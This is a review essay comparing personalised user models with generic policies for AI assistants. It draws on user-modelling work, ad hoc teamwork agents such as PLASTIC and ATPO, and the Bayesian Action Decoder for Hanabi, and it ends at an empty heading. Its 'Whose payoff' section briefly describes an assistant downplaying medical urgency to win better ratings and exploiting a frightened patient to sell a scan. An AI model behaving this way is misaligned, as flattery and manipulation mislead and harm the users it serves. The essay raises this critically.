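# Should an AI assistant model its particular user or act as a generic partner?

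## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

An AI assistant works with many people, so its builders have to decide how much its behaviour should depend on which person it is working with. It can keep a *user model*, which is a representation of one person's habits, knowledge, beliefs, goals or preferences, and draw on it when it acts. Or it can follow a *generic policy*, which is a way of acting that stays the same for every user. Researchers who work on games and robots face the same choice when a program has to cooperate with another program or a human player it has never met. They usually call a representation of that other player a *partner model*.

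Suppose an assistant has to explain a blood test showing a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre, which is too high. A nurse wants the figure, a reminder that blood cells damaged during sampling can falsely raise the reading, and perhaps a prompt to get an ECG. A layperson needs to know what potassium does, why the reading may be wrong, and that they should still phone a doctor today. If the assistant knows who is asking, it can write the explanation that person needs. If it doesn't, it can guess from the wording of the question, ask, or write one explanation that serves both tolerably, with plain words at the top and the figures underneath.

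The problem is much older than chatbots. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) described a telephone call to a drug company in which the right answer depends on whether the caller is a doctor, a patient or an official from the US drug regulator. Rich called the generic design a model of a "canonical user" and thought it more efficient when users are all much alike.

A middle course is to sort partners into a limited set of *partner types* (behaviour patterns a partner might follow), work out which type the current partner seems to fit, and act on that. Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, did this with stereotypes. When a new user typed the name John, Grundy activated an "any person" stereotype, with middling values held at very low confidence, and a "man" stereotype, from which it inferred that John tolerated violence fairly well and disliked romance. Later evidence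 could override either. People may manage with an even simpler model of their partner. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a "one-bit" account of conversation, in which speakers adapt to a listener without an elaborate model and rely on the listener to object when something is unclear.

### Four things a user model can contain

The phrase "user model" covers several kinds of content, and a system can be good at one and hopeless at another.

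Behaviour is the easiest to record. It includes what the partner tends to do and which conventions they follow. A *convention* is a shared rule for interpreting an action or message beyond its literal content. For example, on a hospital ward, "could you look at bed four?" may mean "go now".

Knowledge and beliefs are harder because nobody can observe them directly. A person's *belief* is what they take to be true, while a program's is a probability distribution over facts it cannot observe. In games with hidden cards, a *public belief* is the distribution that follows from the information all players share, so they can all compute it.

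A user's goals change quickly. *Users are individuals* (Rich, 1983) describes a customer who asks the price of a ticket to New York and then when the next plane leaves. The clerk replies that the next plane is full but that there is room on the 8:04. The literal answer, 6:53, would have been no use to someone who wanted to fly there. Tomorrow the same customer may be meeting a passenger off the plane and want a different reply. Lasting preferences, such as a taste for fast-moving plots, stay useful for longer. Rich suggested spending effort on a fact about the user roughly in proportion to how long it will remain usable.

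*Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) gives an example in which behaviour does not reveal what a person believes. A care robot notices that an elderly person hesitates and does not mention their medication. A behavioural profile might record this as "low adherence", but the person may believe they have already taken the pill, may have forgotten, or may be avoiding the subject. Each possibility calls for a different response, so the robot asks. The paper uses the example to argue for keeping these hypotheses separate. It is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it does not show that a robot can tell them apart.

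### The choice as expected return

Suppose partners of kind i turn up with probability p(i), and write R(π, i) for the *expected return*, meaning the average payoff, of following policy π with partner i. The best generic policy is the one π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ p(i) R(π, i)

An assistant that could recognize every partner instantly and at no cost would choose a new π each time. It would earn

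Σ p(i) max R(π, i)

with the maximum over π taken separately for each i. The policy that earns the most with a given partner is the *best response* to that partner. (The best generic policy is a best response as well, but to the whole mixture of partners.) The sum for the informed assistant can never be the smaller one, since with each partner the best response earns at least as much as the compromise does. The gap between the two sums is the most that a user model could be worth in that population. If everyone needs the same thing, the gap is zero.

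Real assistants have to find out who they are dealing with. An adaptive one watches or asks, updates its probabilities, and chooses the best response given its remaining uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates a classic result that new information, leaving aside what it takes to obtain, does not lower the expected payoff as long as the same actions are available before and after. This is roughly because the assistant can always ignore what it learned. But the expected payoff is calculated from the assistant's own beliefs, so an assistant that confidently misreads its users has no such guarantee.

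### When tailoring pays

Now put numbers on the blood test. An explanation for the right reader is worth 10, an explanation for the wrong reader is worth 0, and the compromise text is worth 6 to everyone. If the assistant's guess is right with probability q, tailoring earns 10q on average. It beats the compromise only when 10q > 6, that is, when the guess is right more than 60% of the time. In general, if a right guess pays r, a wrong guess w and the generic answer g, the break-even point is

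q* = (g − w) / (r − w)

The reasoning goes back at least to Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and opened the calendar only if that probability passed a threshold calculated from how much the user stood to gain or lose if the program acted or didn't. The threshold varied with the circumstances. For example, it was higher when the user was deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar window would be more disruptive then.

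The same happens when a wrong explanation does harm. If the layperson gets the nurse's version, misses the urgency and stays at home, w is well below zero. The table shows this effect and adds the option of asking "are you a clinician?" Asking always leads to the right text, so it earns 9 after subtracting 1 for the question.

| Payoff of a wrong guess | Guess beats the generic answer above | Guess beats asking above |
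|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| −5 | 73% | 93% |
| −10 | 80% | 95% |
| −30 | 90% | 97.5% |

When the burden of asking is this small, asking is better than writing the compromise text, since 9 is more than 6. The compromise is better once the burden exceeds 4. If the assistant remembers the answer, the burden is spread over later conversations. Each tailored reply gains 4 over the compromise, so even a tedious questionnaire with a burden of 10 is worthwhile by the third reply.

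If 80% of the people who ask are laypeople, always writing for laypeople averages 8 points, and this is a generic policy too. Suppose the wording of a question points to the right group three times in four, for nurses and laypeople alike. An assistant that simply follows the wording averages 7.5, which is worse than ignoring it. An assistant can instead combine the wording with the base rate. When the wording suggests a layperson, the assistant can be 92% sure and writes for one. When the wording suggests a nurse, there is still a 57% chance that the reader is a layperson. Neither guess reaches the 60% needed to beat the compromise, so the assistant uses the compromise. This policy averages 8.1, only 0.1 more than always writing for laypeople, even though the wording is right three times in four.

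### What the payoffs look like in practice

The figures above are invented, and real ones are scarce. The closest study to the blood-test case is *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 lay readers read summaries of medical research. For three of the texts, readers got a standard summary written by experts. For another three, they first asked a chatbot questions, and it then wrote a summary based on what they had asked. Mean comprehension scores were 9.03 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the personal ones; 27 people did better with the personal version and 13 did worse. The two conditions also differed in length, style and the chance to ask questions, and everyone read the experts' summaries first, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference.

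In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had language models write summaries with and without a reader's profile. With a structured profile, GPT-5.2 covered more of the help readers had requested (0.55 against 0.33, out of 1), but the share of its added explanations supported by medical literature fell from 0.64 to 0.51. The check used only five retrieved snippets per claim, so an unsupported explanation may still be true. Still, the result suggests that a correct guess about the reader does not always yield the full 10.

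Asking has had better results, at least with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant that asks only when the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of the question. In a household planning test, where the simulated user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. When given a few example users to reason from, it scored about 6 points higher than the assistant that always asked. It also asked less when the user could correct a finished answer. In the blood test example, if the reader can repair a wrong guess at a loss of 2, the wrong guess is still worth 8, and the assistant should guess without asking.

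That depends on the reader noticing the mistake, and questions may make this less likely. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions first. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement in the brief, such as having the lock installed within a week. The people who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking, and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error when it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about. The assistant's answers to them also followed the preferences they had stated, so the study does not separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that fits. Either way, asking seems to have a drawback beyond the few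 seconds it takes to reply.

### Partners who have never met

Much of the experimental evidence comes from cooperative games, where the score is an undisputed measure of success. Researchers often train programs for these games through *self-play*, in which a program practises with a copy of itself. Its self-play score, which is its score with that copy, can differ enormously from its *cross-play* score, which is its score with a separately trained partner.

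Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show why with a toy game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Programs that train together through self-play settle on a lever and score 1 every time. Programs that trained separately can settle on different levers, and two strangers choosing at random match only one time in ten. If one lever pays only 0.9, strangers who both choose it score 0.9, while strangers who choose at random among the other nine average 0.11. Self-play never learns to choose the 0.9 lever, because programs that train together can score 1 by settling on any of the others.

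Another remedy is *population-robust training*, which trains one policy with many different partners so that it works acceptably with new ones. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) calls exposure to a diverse population of teammates a dominant method. When the eventual partners are people, researchers often train or test with a *human proxy*, a program that imitates recorded human play.

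Two research problems deal with strangers, and they differ in how much time the agent has to learn. *Ad hoc teamwork* is cooperation with unknown teammates without prior agreement, usually by learning about them during the task. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with the example of passers-by who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. They proposed comparing two agents by repeatedly drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one random member with each agent in turn, and adding up the scores. They wrote that the agent should learn a teammate's strategy and play the best response if that strategy is fixed, but that the analysis quickly becomes intricate if the teammate is also adapting. In most later work, the agent learns by updating the probabilities it assigns to different types of partner.

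*Zero-shot coordination* allows no such period. Two agents from different builders meet once and play the policies they arrived with. Those policies can react to moves within the game, but nobody retrains them or collects data on the partner first. Hu and colleagues also assume that the partner was built for first meetings, whereas an ad hoc teammate may be an old program that nobody can alter. The terminology is not settled, and *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. The time available matters more for the choice between modelling and staying generic. A chatbot's first reply to a new user is close to a zero-shot problem, so the chatbot has to rely mostly on a good generic policy. By the fortieth conversation, a chatbot with *long-term memory*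 (notes about the user that it stores and puts back into later conversations) has had plenty of time to learn.

### Whose payoff

All of these calculations assume that the assistant and the user have the same goals. Stone and colleagues assume perfectly aligned goals, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the assistant the user's own reward. A deployed assistant may optimize for something else, such as satisfaction or sales. Even satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit. In Chan and colleagues' study, readers' ratings of the summaries did not correlate with how much they had understood.

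A user model can be completely accurate and still be used against the person it describes. An assistant that knows a patient is frightened can explain the potassium result more gently. It can also play down the urgency because reassurance gets better ratings, which is *sycophancy*, or use the fear to sell a private scan, which is manipulation. A better model makes all three more effective, and we can't tell from a higher expected return which one the assistant is doing.

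## Agents that join unknown teams in pursuit and robot soccer

When all players in a game share one score, an agent has no reason to use its partner model against the partner, so the remaining question is whether the model is worth having. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this in *Making Friends on the Fly* with PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), an agent that joins a team without being told how its members behave. It tries to work out which of its past teams the new one resembles. Later researchers have used a similar idea to choose a specialist policy in the cooking game Overcooked and to give language-model agents a model of their partner.

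### The two games

In pursuit, four predators chase one prey on a grid whose edges wrap around, so a predator that walks off the right side comes back on the left. The prey moves at random. The predators see everyone's position, all move at the same time, and capture the prey by occupying the four cells around it. The prey then reappears somewhere else, and the score is the number of captures in 500 steps.

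PLASTIC controls one of the predators, and its best move depends on what the other three do. A "greedy" predator heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey and ignores the others. A "teammate-aware" predator lets whichever predator is farthest away take the closest cell, and assumes that others will get out of its way when necessary.

The soccer game is half field offense, a shortened form of simulated robot soccer. The attackers start near midfield with the ball and have 50 seconds to score. They lose if the defenders capture the ball or the ball leaves the half of the field in play. The small version has two attackers against two defenders, and the full version has four against five. PLASTIC controls one attacker and chooses among moves such as shooting, dribbling or passing to a particular teammate. Its teammates are programs that other groups built. Six were among the top eight entries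 in the 2013 RoboCup competition, and the seventh is agent2d, public code that many teams build on.

### Learning from past teammates

PLASTIC first collects experience with past teammates and stores what it learns about each type. It gives every stored type a starting probability, normally the same for all. During a new game, it repeatedly acts on the current probabilities, observes what its teammates do, and shifts probability towards the types that best predicted their actions.

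PLASTIC-Model, one of two versions, stores predictions of behaviour. For each past type of predator, it trains a decision tree on 50,000 observed steps. The tree is a branching series of questions about the position that ends in a probability for each possible move. To choose its own move, PLASTIC-Model simulates many continuations of the game. In each one, it draws a type according to how probable each type currently is and makes the simulated teammates behave that way. It then takes the move with the best estimated result across the simulations. If two types are equally likely, it can find a move that works tolerably with both.

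Soccer is too complicated for this kind of simulation, so PLASTIC-Policy instead learns one policy in advance for each past team, from 100,000 practice attacks with that team. To recognize a team, it finds the most similar moment in its records of each past team and compares what happened next in those records with what just happened. It then follows the policy for the most probable team, whether that team's probability is 51% or 99%. In the blood-test example, an assistant that worked this way would always write for its best guess about the user and never use the compromise text.

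PLASTIC-Policy can handle bigger games, but Mirsky and colleagues point out that planning with individual types is better suited to teams with a new mix of members. Seven types of player can form 84 different trios if positions don't matter. PLASTIC-Model could describe them all with seven models, while PLASTIC-Policy would need a policy for each trio.

### Updating the probabilities

The standard way to update is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each type's probability by the probability it gave to the observed action, then rescales so that the total is 1:

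P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

Suppose types A and B each start with probability 0.5. The teammate then takes an action that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. Multiplying each type's starting probability by the probability of the action gives 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2.

PLASTIC uses a slower rule, the polynomial weights algorithm. It gives each type a loss and reduces the type's weight accordingly:

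loss = 1 − P(action | type)

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The rate η can be at most 0.5. Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains*, settled on 0.1 for soccer by experiment. With that rate, the same observation gives

A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.49

B: 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.46

After rescaling, A has about 0.52 and B about 0.48. A would need 22 observations like this in a row to reach 0.8, which it reaches after one under Bayes' rule.

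PLASTIC updates slowly because its stored types are only approximations. Suppose a good model of a predator gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the first 20 moves, and then the predator makes a move to which the model gave zero. Under Bayes' rule, the model's probability drops to zero and never recovers, even if the only alternative is a model that gives 0.2 to each of the five possible moves. Under PLASTIC's rule, one mistake reduces a model's weight by at most a tenth, and the good model still has about 81% after the unexpected move. Barrett and colleagues found in informal tests that PLASTIC's rule worked better when the true type was not among those stored.

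They also write that the rule is guaranteed to converge on the true type if the agent already has a model of it. That is right for teammates who always do the same thing in the same situation, but it can fail when teammates act partly at random. For example, if a player passes 60% of the time and dribbles 40%, a model with exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.48, while a model that always predicts a pass has an average loss of only 0.40. In the long run, PLASTIC's rule therefore gives more weight to the wrong model, which Bayes' rule would discard at the first dribble. This drawback of penalising mistakes mildly doesn't seem to have mattered much in the experiments.

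### What adapting was worth

In pursuit, Barrett and colleagues first gave a planning agent a correct model of its teammates, to see what planning alone could achieve, and compared it with a predator that behaves like the rest of the team. Behaving like the team is a poor strategy when the team isn't very good. On a 20 × 20 grid, with teammates that keep picking new destinations around the prey, the team made 2.60 captures with that predator and 14.47 with the planning agent.

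The harder test used 29 teams that computer science students had written for a class assignment without considering that strangers might join. PLASTIC-Model had only four hand-written types, none of them correct, but it still averaged 13.36 captures, against 9.97 for copying. An agent with the true model did better than both.

The four types predicted the students' programs poorly, scoring 0.098 on Barrett and colleagues' scale, where 0 is no better than treating every move as equally likely and 1 is perfect. The agent could presumably manage with such poor predictions because nearly every predator tries to get next to the prey. When the agent instead learned models from the other 28 student teams, the score rose to 0.280, close to the 0.301 reached when it had also watched the current team. Including the current team still produced more captures.

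These teams may be less unfamiliar than they sound, since all the students had the same assignment. PLASTIC again beat copying by a wide margin in a further test with 12 teams from the previous year's class, but one of the paper's authors had taught both classes. The pursuit tests also lack the most important comparison for this report, between a partner model and a generic policy. The copying predator isn't generic, because it plays differently on every team.

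For the soccer experiment, Barrett and colleagues also trained a generic policy on the pooled practice data from all seven teams. In the small version of the game, this policy scored in 38.2% of attacks. PLASTIC-Policy beat it and, within 25 attacks, performed about as well as an agent that knew its team from the start. A slower method, which tried out the seven specialist policies and kept track of which ones scored, levelled off at 41.8%. Using the right specialist instead of the generic policy therefore seems to raise the scoring rate by roughly four percentage points.

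In the full version, the generic policy scored 35.0% of the time and no method got above about 38%, so knowing the team added at most about three percentage points. PLASTIC-Policy scored significantly more often than the generic policy from the third attack onwards. Trial and error took 12,000 attacks to overtake it. Each attack gives trial and error only one result, a goal or a miss, which is weak evidence about which policy suits a team, whereas PLASTIC learns from every movement.

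The slow update rule did little harm here. After five attacks, or about four minutes of play at most, the right team had the highest probability 90% of the time. In the small version, the right team's probability took more than 15 attacks to pass 90%, but PLASTIC-Policy only uses which team is most probable.

Two features of the soccer experiment favour PLASTIC. First, the agent had already practised with all seven teams, though the paper describes them as previously unknown, and it only had to work out which one it had joined. Second, the generic policy chose its moves from the current positions alone, so it could not respond to how a teammate had played earlier. A generic policy with some memory might have narrowed the already small gap.

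### A team that matches nothing in store

PLASTIC's probabilities always add up to 1 over the stored types, so they rank the types without measuring how well any of them fits. Suppose a teammate makes a move to which type A gave 2% and type B gave 1%. Both models were badly wrong, yet Bayes' rule raises A from 50% to 67%, and a few more surprises of the same kind will make the agent almost certain of A. PLASTIC's own update rule hardly changes the probabilities. This helps PLASTIC-Model, which goes on planning for both types. It helps PLASTIC-Policy much less, because that version commits to A's policy even when A is only slightly more probable.

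Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their agent "may perform arbitrarily poorly" with teammates who are far from anything it has seen. Learning a new policy from scratch would take too long, so they suggest falling back on a policy with a known minimum score, but they say that how to calculate one for games like these is an open question. An earlier algorithm by Chakraborty and Stone, for simple games with a table of payoffs, switches to a safe strategy of this kind when nothing explains the teammate's behaviour. Barrett and colleagues note that the guaranteed score is often low compared with what the team could have earned.

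A generic policy is an obvious fallback, even without a guarantee. To know when to use it, the agent would have to notice that all its types are predicting its partners' moves badly, for example by checking whether a dummy type that gives every move the same probability predicts them better.

Briefly observing a new team can also help. PLASTIC-Model observed 100 steps of a new student team and combined them with its records of 28 others to build one extra model. It then made significantly more captures than with the old models alone. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) takes a similar approach with PLASTIC-Policy, reusing the parameters of earlier policies to learn a new one. In half field offense, the resulting agent played close to optimally from the start with teams that differed significantly from those in its library.

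### When the agent can't see what its teammates do

PLASTIC-Model can observe everyone's position and every move. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, removed these advantages. In most of their games, their agent, ATPO, sees only the cells around it and sometimes misses what is there. It never observes its teammates' actions directly and is not told the score. It may not be told the task either, so each model in its library describes both a task and a way of carrying it out.

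For every stored model, ATPO keeps a separate belief about the state of the game. It uses that belief to predict the agent's next observation, then applies Bayes' rule to what the agent observes instead of to the teammate's action. Suppose the greedy model predicts that the teammate is now beside the agent, but the agent sees an empty cell. The greedy model's probability falls, but not to zero, because ATPO accounts for the agent sometimes failing to see a neighbour. ATPO then chooses the agent's move by mixing the stored policies, each weighted by its model's probability.

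Ribeiro and colleagues compared ATPO with an agent that knew the correct model and with one that followed a randomly chosen stored policy at every step. Finishing the task earns 100 points, and each step before that subtracts 1. The table gives averages over 32 games.

| Game | What the agent had to identify | Correct model known | ATPO | Random stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Teammate | 86.97 | 86.41 | 81.34 |
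| Pursuit | Task | 88.03 | 82.59 | 47.59 |
| Pursuit | Both | 84.44 | 82.72 | 35.34 |
| Overcooked | Teammate | 39.00 | 25.31 | 27.94 |

When only the teammate's style was uncertain, ATPO scored about five points more than random choice in pursuit and slightly less in Overcooked. Scores varied so much from game to game that both differences could be due to chance. When the task was uncertain (for instance, which sides of the prey the two hunters had to stand on), recognizing the task added at least 35 points. Knowing what the partner is trying to do seems to matter much more than knowing its style.

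Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, found something similar in games where players may want different things and each shows a noisy sign of its goals. Their agent had an extra component that learned to predict the teammate's actions. This component helped less the more clearly the teammate's goals were visible. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who types a clear request has already given the assistant much of what a user model could add.

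ATPO identifies the right model quickly, on average ranking it most probable after 5 steps and assigning it about 90% probability after 20. But the right model was always in the library, so these results don't show how ATPO performs with an unfamiliar team.

Ribeiro and colleagues also prove a limit on how much ATPO can lose by not knowing the model in advance. One term in the limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so its average per step shrinks as games get longer. With the rewards and 50-step games used in some of these experiments, however, that term is about 20 million, roughly a hundred times more than the agent could possibly lose, so the limit is of no practical use in games this short.

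### What a guarantee covers

Another approach is to test policies on recorded games before using them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses a Seldonian method, which limits unwanted behaviour first and looks for high rewards second. The designer supplies a list of candidate policies, a set of recordings, and a minimum average for some measure, such as how often the agent and its teammates choose the same action. For each candidate, the algorithm uses the recordings to estimate this average and calculate a cautious lower limit for its true value. It discards any candidate whose lower limit is below the minimum, then returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none remains.

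The guarantee has the form

P(g(π) ≥ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where g(π) is the average score of policy π on the requirement, d is the threshold, and δ is the risk the designer accepts. With δ = 0.05, at most one set of recordings in twenty would lead the algorithm to approve a policy whose true average is below the threshold. The algorithm divides δ by the number of candidates, so that testing a long list doesn't raise the risk. The guarantee covers an average over many games, and any single game can still go badly. It also applies to a policy chosen in advance and says nothing about an agent like PLASTIC that revises its choice during play. Zorzi and colleagues leave that to future work.

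The algorithm makes its estimates by reweighting the recordings. If the agent in a recording waited at some point with probability 0.5, and the candidate would have waited with probability 0.75, that step multiplies the recording's weight by 1.5. The teammates' probabilities cancel out if the teammates behave the same way in both cases. The algorithm guesses the teammates' types only to make the estimates less noisy. If it guesses wrong, it needs more recordings, but the guarantee still holds. This is an improvement on PLASTIC, where a wrong guess can lead to the wrong policy.

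The method needs other assumptions instead. The designer must know the policies that produced the recordings, and those policies must have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Teammates must also respond to a given situation the same way in real use as they did in the recordings, whichever policy the agent follows. A person who comes to trust a warehouse robot and stops watching where it is going would break this last assumption.

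Zorzi and colleagues try two ways of calculating the lower limit. The empirical Bernstein inequality is valid for any number of recordings. The more familiar Student's t needs fewer recordings but is only approximate, because it treats the average of the estimates as normally distributed.

They tested both in three small games. In Chain World, where three agents advance by choosing the same action, the algorithm never approved an unreliable policy, while a method that picked the policy with the highest estimated reward selected an unreliable one 10% to 25% of the time. In a two-player version of blackjack, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 recorded games before it regularly approved any policy, and with fewer games Student's t occasionally let a bad one through. In a two-player foraging game, the algorithm made no bad choices, but even with 10,000 recordings and the less strict limit it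 returned a policy only about 75% of the time. An agent that has just joined an unknown team has no usable recordings, because they have to feature the same teammates it will later work with.

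## The Bayesian Action Decoder in the card game Hanabi

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) presents BAD, an agent trained for the two-player version of the card game Hanabi, where for a time it had the best published score. BAD has access to the exact rule its partner uses to choose moves, and uses it to infer what the partner can see. PLASTIC, by contrast, can observe the whole pitch but has to infer how its teammates behave.

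### The rules for two players

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players work together to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add, so a perfect game is worth 25. Each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

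- Play a card. If it is the next one its pile needs, it joins the pile. If not, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which recovers a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to tell the partner which of their cards have a particular colour or rank, such as "your second and fourth cards are red". The hint has to cover every matching card, and there must be at least one.

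The team starts with eight hint tokens, the maximum, and earns one back by completing a pile. Players replace the cards they play or discard, and once someone draws the last card, each player has one more turn. Losing the third life ends the game at once. Under the published rules, the team then scores zero, but many researchers let it keep the points it had.

Hint tokens are scarce. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Giving the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team wants to play would take 50 hints if each hint picked out one card.

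### What a hint conveys beyond its content

Good players make up for the shortage by drawing information from their partner's choice of action as well as from the content of a hint. Suppose your partner tells you that your newest card is green. You would learn the colour even from a hint chosen at random. But your partner used a scarce hint token on this card when they could have hinted at another or discarded. If the two of you have agreed to name a card's colour only when it is playable, you should play it, even though you don't know its rank.

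Not giving a hint can be informative too. If your partner always warns you when you are about to discard an irreplaceable card, and this time they discard one of their own cards instead, you can assume yours is safe to discard.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how many points this second kind of information adds. It describes an agent trained to rely only on the literal content of hints and draw no conclusions from its partner's choices. Playing with a copy of itself, the agent averaged 20.92 points, about three fewer than BAD.

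### From an action to a belief

BAD divides the game into public and private features. Both players know the public features, which are the piles, the discards, the remaining tokens and lives, and every hint and move so far. The private features are the cards in the two hands, each of which only one player can see.

Reasoning about private features can go on for ever. To interpret your hint, I need to know what you believed about your own hand, which depends on how you interpreted my last hint, which depends on what you thought I believed. BAD avoids this regress with a public belief:

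B = P(private features | all public features so far)

Since both players can compute it, neither has to guess at the other's version.

A player who acted on the public belief alone would ignore their partner's cards, which they can see. BAD solves this by choosing a rule before it takes the private information into account. The rule is like an instruction from a coach who can see the table but neither hand: "If your partner's newest card is playable, hint red. Otherwise, discard." Foerster and colleagues call such a rule a *partial policy*. It assigns an action to each set of cards the player might see, and the player takes the action assigned to the partner's actual hand. In BAD, a neural network chooses the rule, and each player runs an identical copy of the network, so both know the rule.

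After the action, both players update the public belief:

P(f | u, B, π̂) ∝ 1[π̂(f) = u] × P(f | B)

Here f is a hand the acting player might have seen, u is the action, and π̂ is the partial policy. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the policy prescribes u for that hand and 0 if it doesn't. The update keeps the hands for which the policy would have chosen this action, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

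Suppose the public belief gives your newest card a 30% chance of being playable, and your partner is following the coach's rule above. The chance rises to 100% if they hint red and falls to zero if they discard. If the rule were instead to hint red whatever the card was, the hint could change the 30% only through its literal content. The meaning of an action therefore depends on what your partner would have done if they had seen different cards.

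BAD learns its rules by trial and error in self-play, so it has to experiment, but random moves make poor signals. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that if one player sometimes moves at random, the other player's updated belief always keeps part of the old one, because any move might have been an accident. BAD experiments with whole rules instead. It might try "action 1 for a playable card, action 2 otherwise" in one game and the reverse in another. The two players share a random seed before the game, so they always draw the same rule and know exactly what each other's actions mean, even while they experiment.

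### Keeping the calculation manageable

The exact update would have to cover about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands at the start of a two-player game. BAD instead keeps a separate probability distribution for each card position, which treats the cards as independent. This is an approximation, because if your newest card is the red 5, no other card can be.

The simplification changes the update slightly. The rule may depend on several cards at once, so an action may only make a given card more or less likely, without ruling it in or out. BAD draws thousands of complete hands from its current belief and counts how often the rule would have produced the observed action for each possible card. Suppose the rule would have produced a red hint in 60% of the sampled hands where your newest card is a white 1, but in only 3% of those where it is a white 4. A red hint then multiplies the odds of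 a white 1 relative to a white 4 by 20.

For each position, BAD multiplies the number of copies of a card not yet accounted for, a 1 or 0 for whether the literal hints allow that card, and the likelihood of all the actions so far. It then repeatedly corrects for copies that are probably in other positions. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final test.

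BAD acts on a belief that is 99% this result and 1% a belief based only on card counts and literal hints. Foerster and colleagues added the 1% for numerical stability. It keeps the probability of every card consistent with the literal evidence above zero, but it isn't an estimate of how often a partner might break the convention.

### How well it played

Foerster and colleagues picked their best agent and tested it in 100,000 new games with a copy of itself. The table compares it with two hand-coded bots and with two neural networks that had a memory of the game but did not calculate what each action implied. Teams in this table keep their points when they run out of lives.

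| Player | Mean score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-coded) | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Network given card counts and literal hints | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| The same, with corrections between positions | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |

The better of the two networks is the most useful comparison, since it also learned by self-play and could develop its own conventions. BAD's explicit calculation raised the score by about a quarter of a point and the share of perfect games by 11 percentage points. There was little room to improve, since the best known result for players who cheat by looking at their own cards is 24.9. BAD closed about a quarter of the gap between the network's score and that result.

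Foerster and colleagues measured how far players' beliefs about each card were from the truth, and found that interpreting actions through conventions removed about 40% of the uncertainty left by card counting and literal hints. They also say that roughly 40% of the information came through conventions, which is not quite the same. Suppose a player begins 4 bits short of knowing a card (a bit being the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), card counting and literal hints reduce the shortfall to 2 bits, and conventions reduce it to 1.2. Conventions would have removed 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supplied only 0.8 of the 2.8 bits gained, or 29%.

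Later methods beat BAD's record. If a team that loses all its lives scores zero, BAD averages 23.92. Under that rule, Hu and Foerster reached 24.08 with a simpler method, in which each agent in training sees both the move its partner made and the move its partner would have made without experimenting. Their ordinary networks, with neither this method nor an explicit public belief, reached 23.97. The comparison is a little unfair to BAD, which had trained under the more lenient scoring, but a score this high evidently doesn't require an explicit public belief. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, later raised the two-player average to 24.62, with 75.9% perfect games, by having agents look ahead before each move. In their best version, the search starts from the public belief and assumes that both players will follow whatever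 plan it finds.

General-purpose language models have done much less well. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. The researchers also gave the models a list of the cards each position could still hold, the literal part of BAD's belief. In a small test with Grok-3-mini, removing this list from an earlier benchmark's prompt raised the average from 14.5 to 15.4, while adding instructions to calculate probabilities step by step, along with other help, brought it to 16.1. These averages come from ten attempts at a single deal, so the differences may be chance, but the model doesn't seem to have made much use of a belief it was given.

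### "Red" means "play your newest card"

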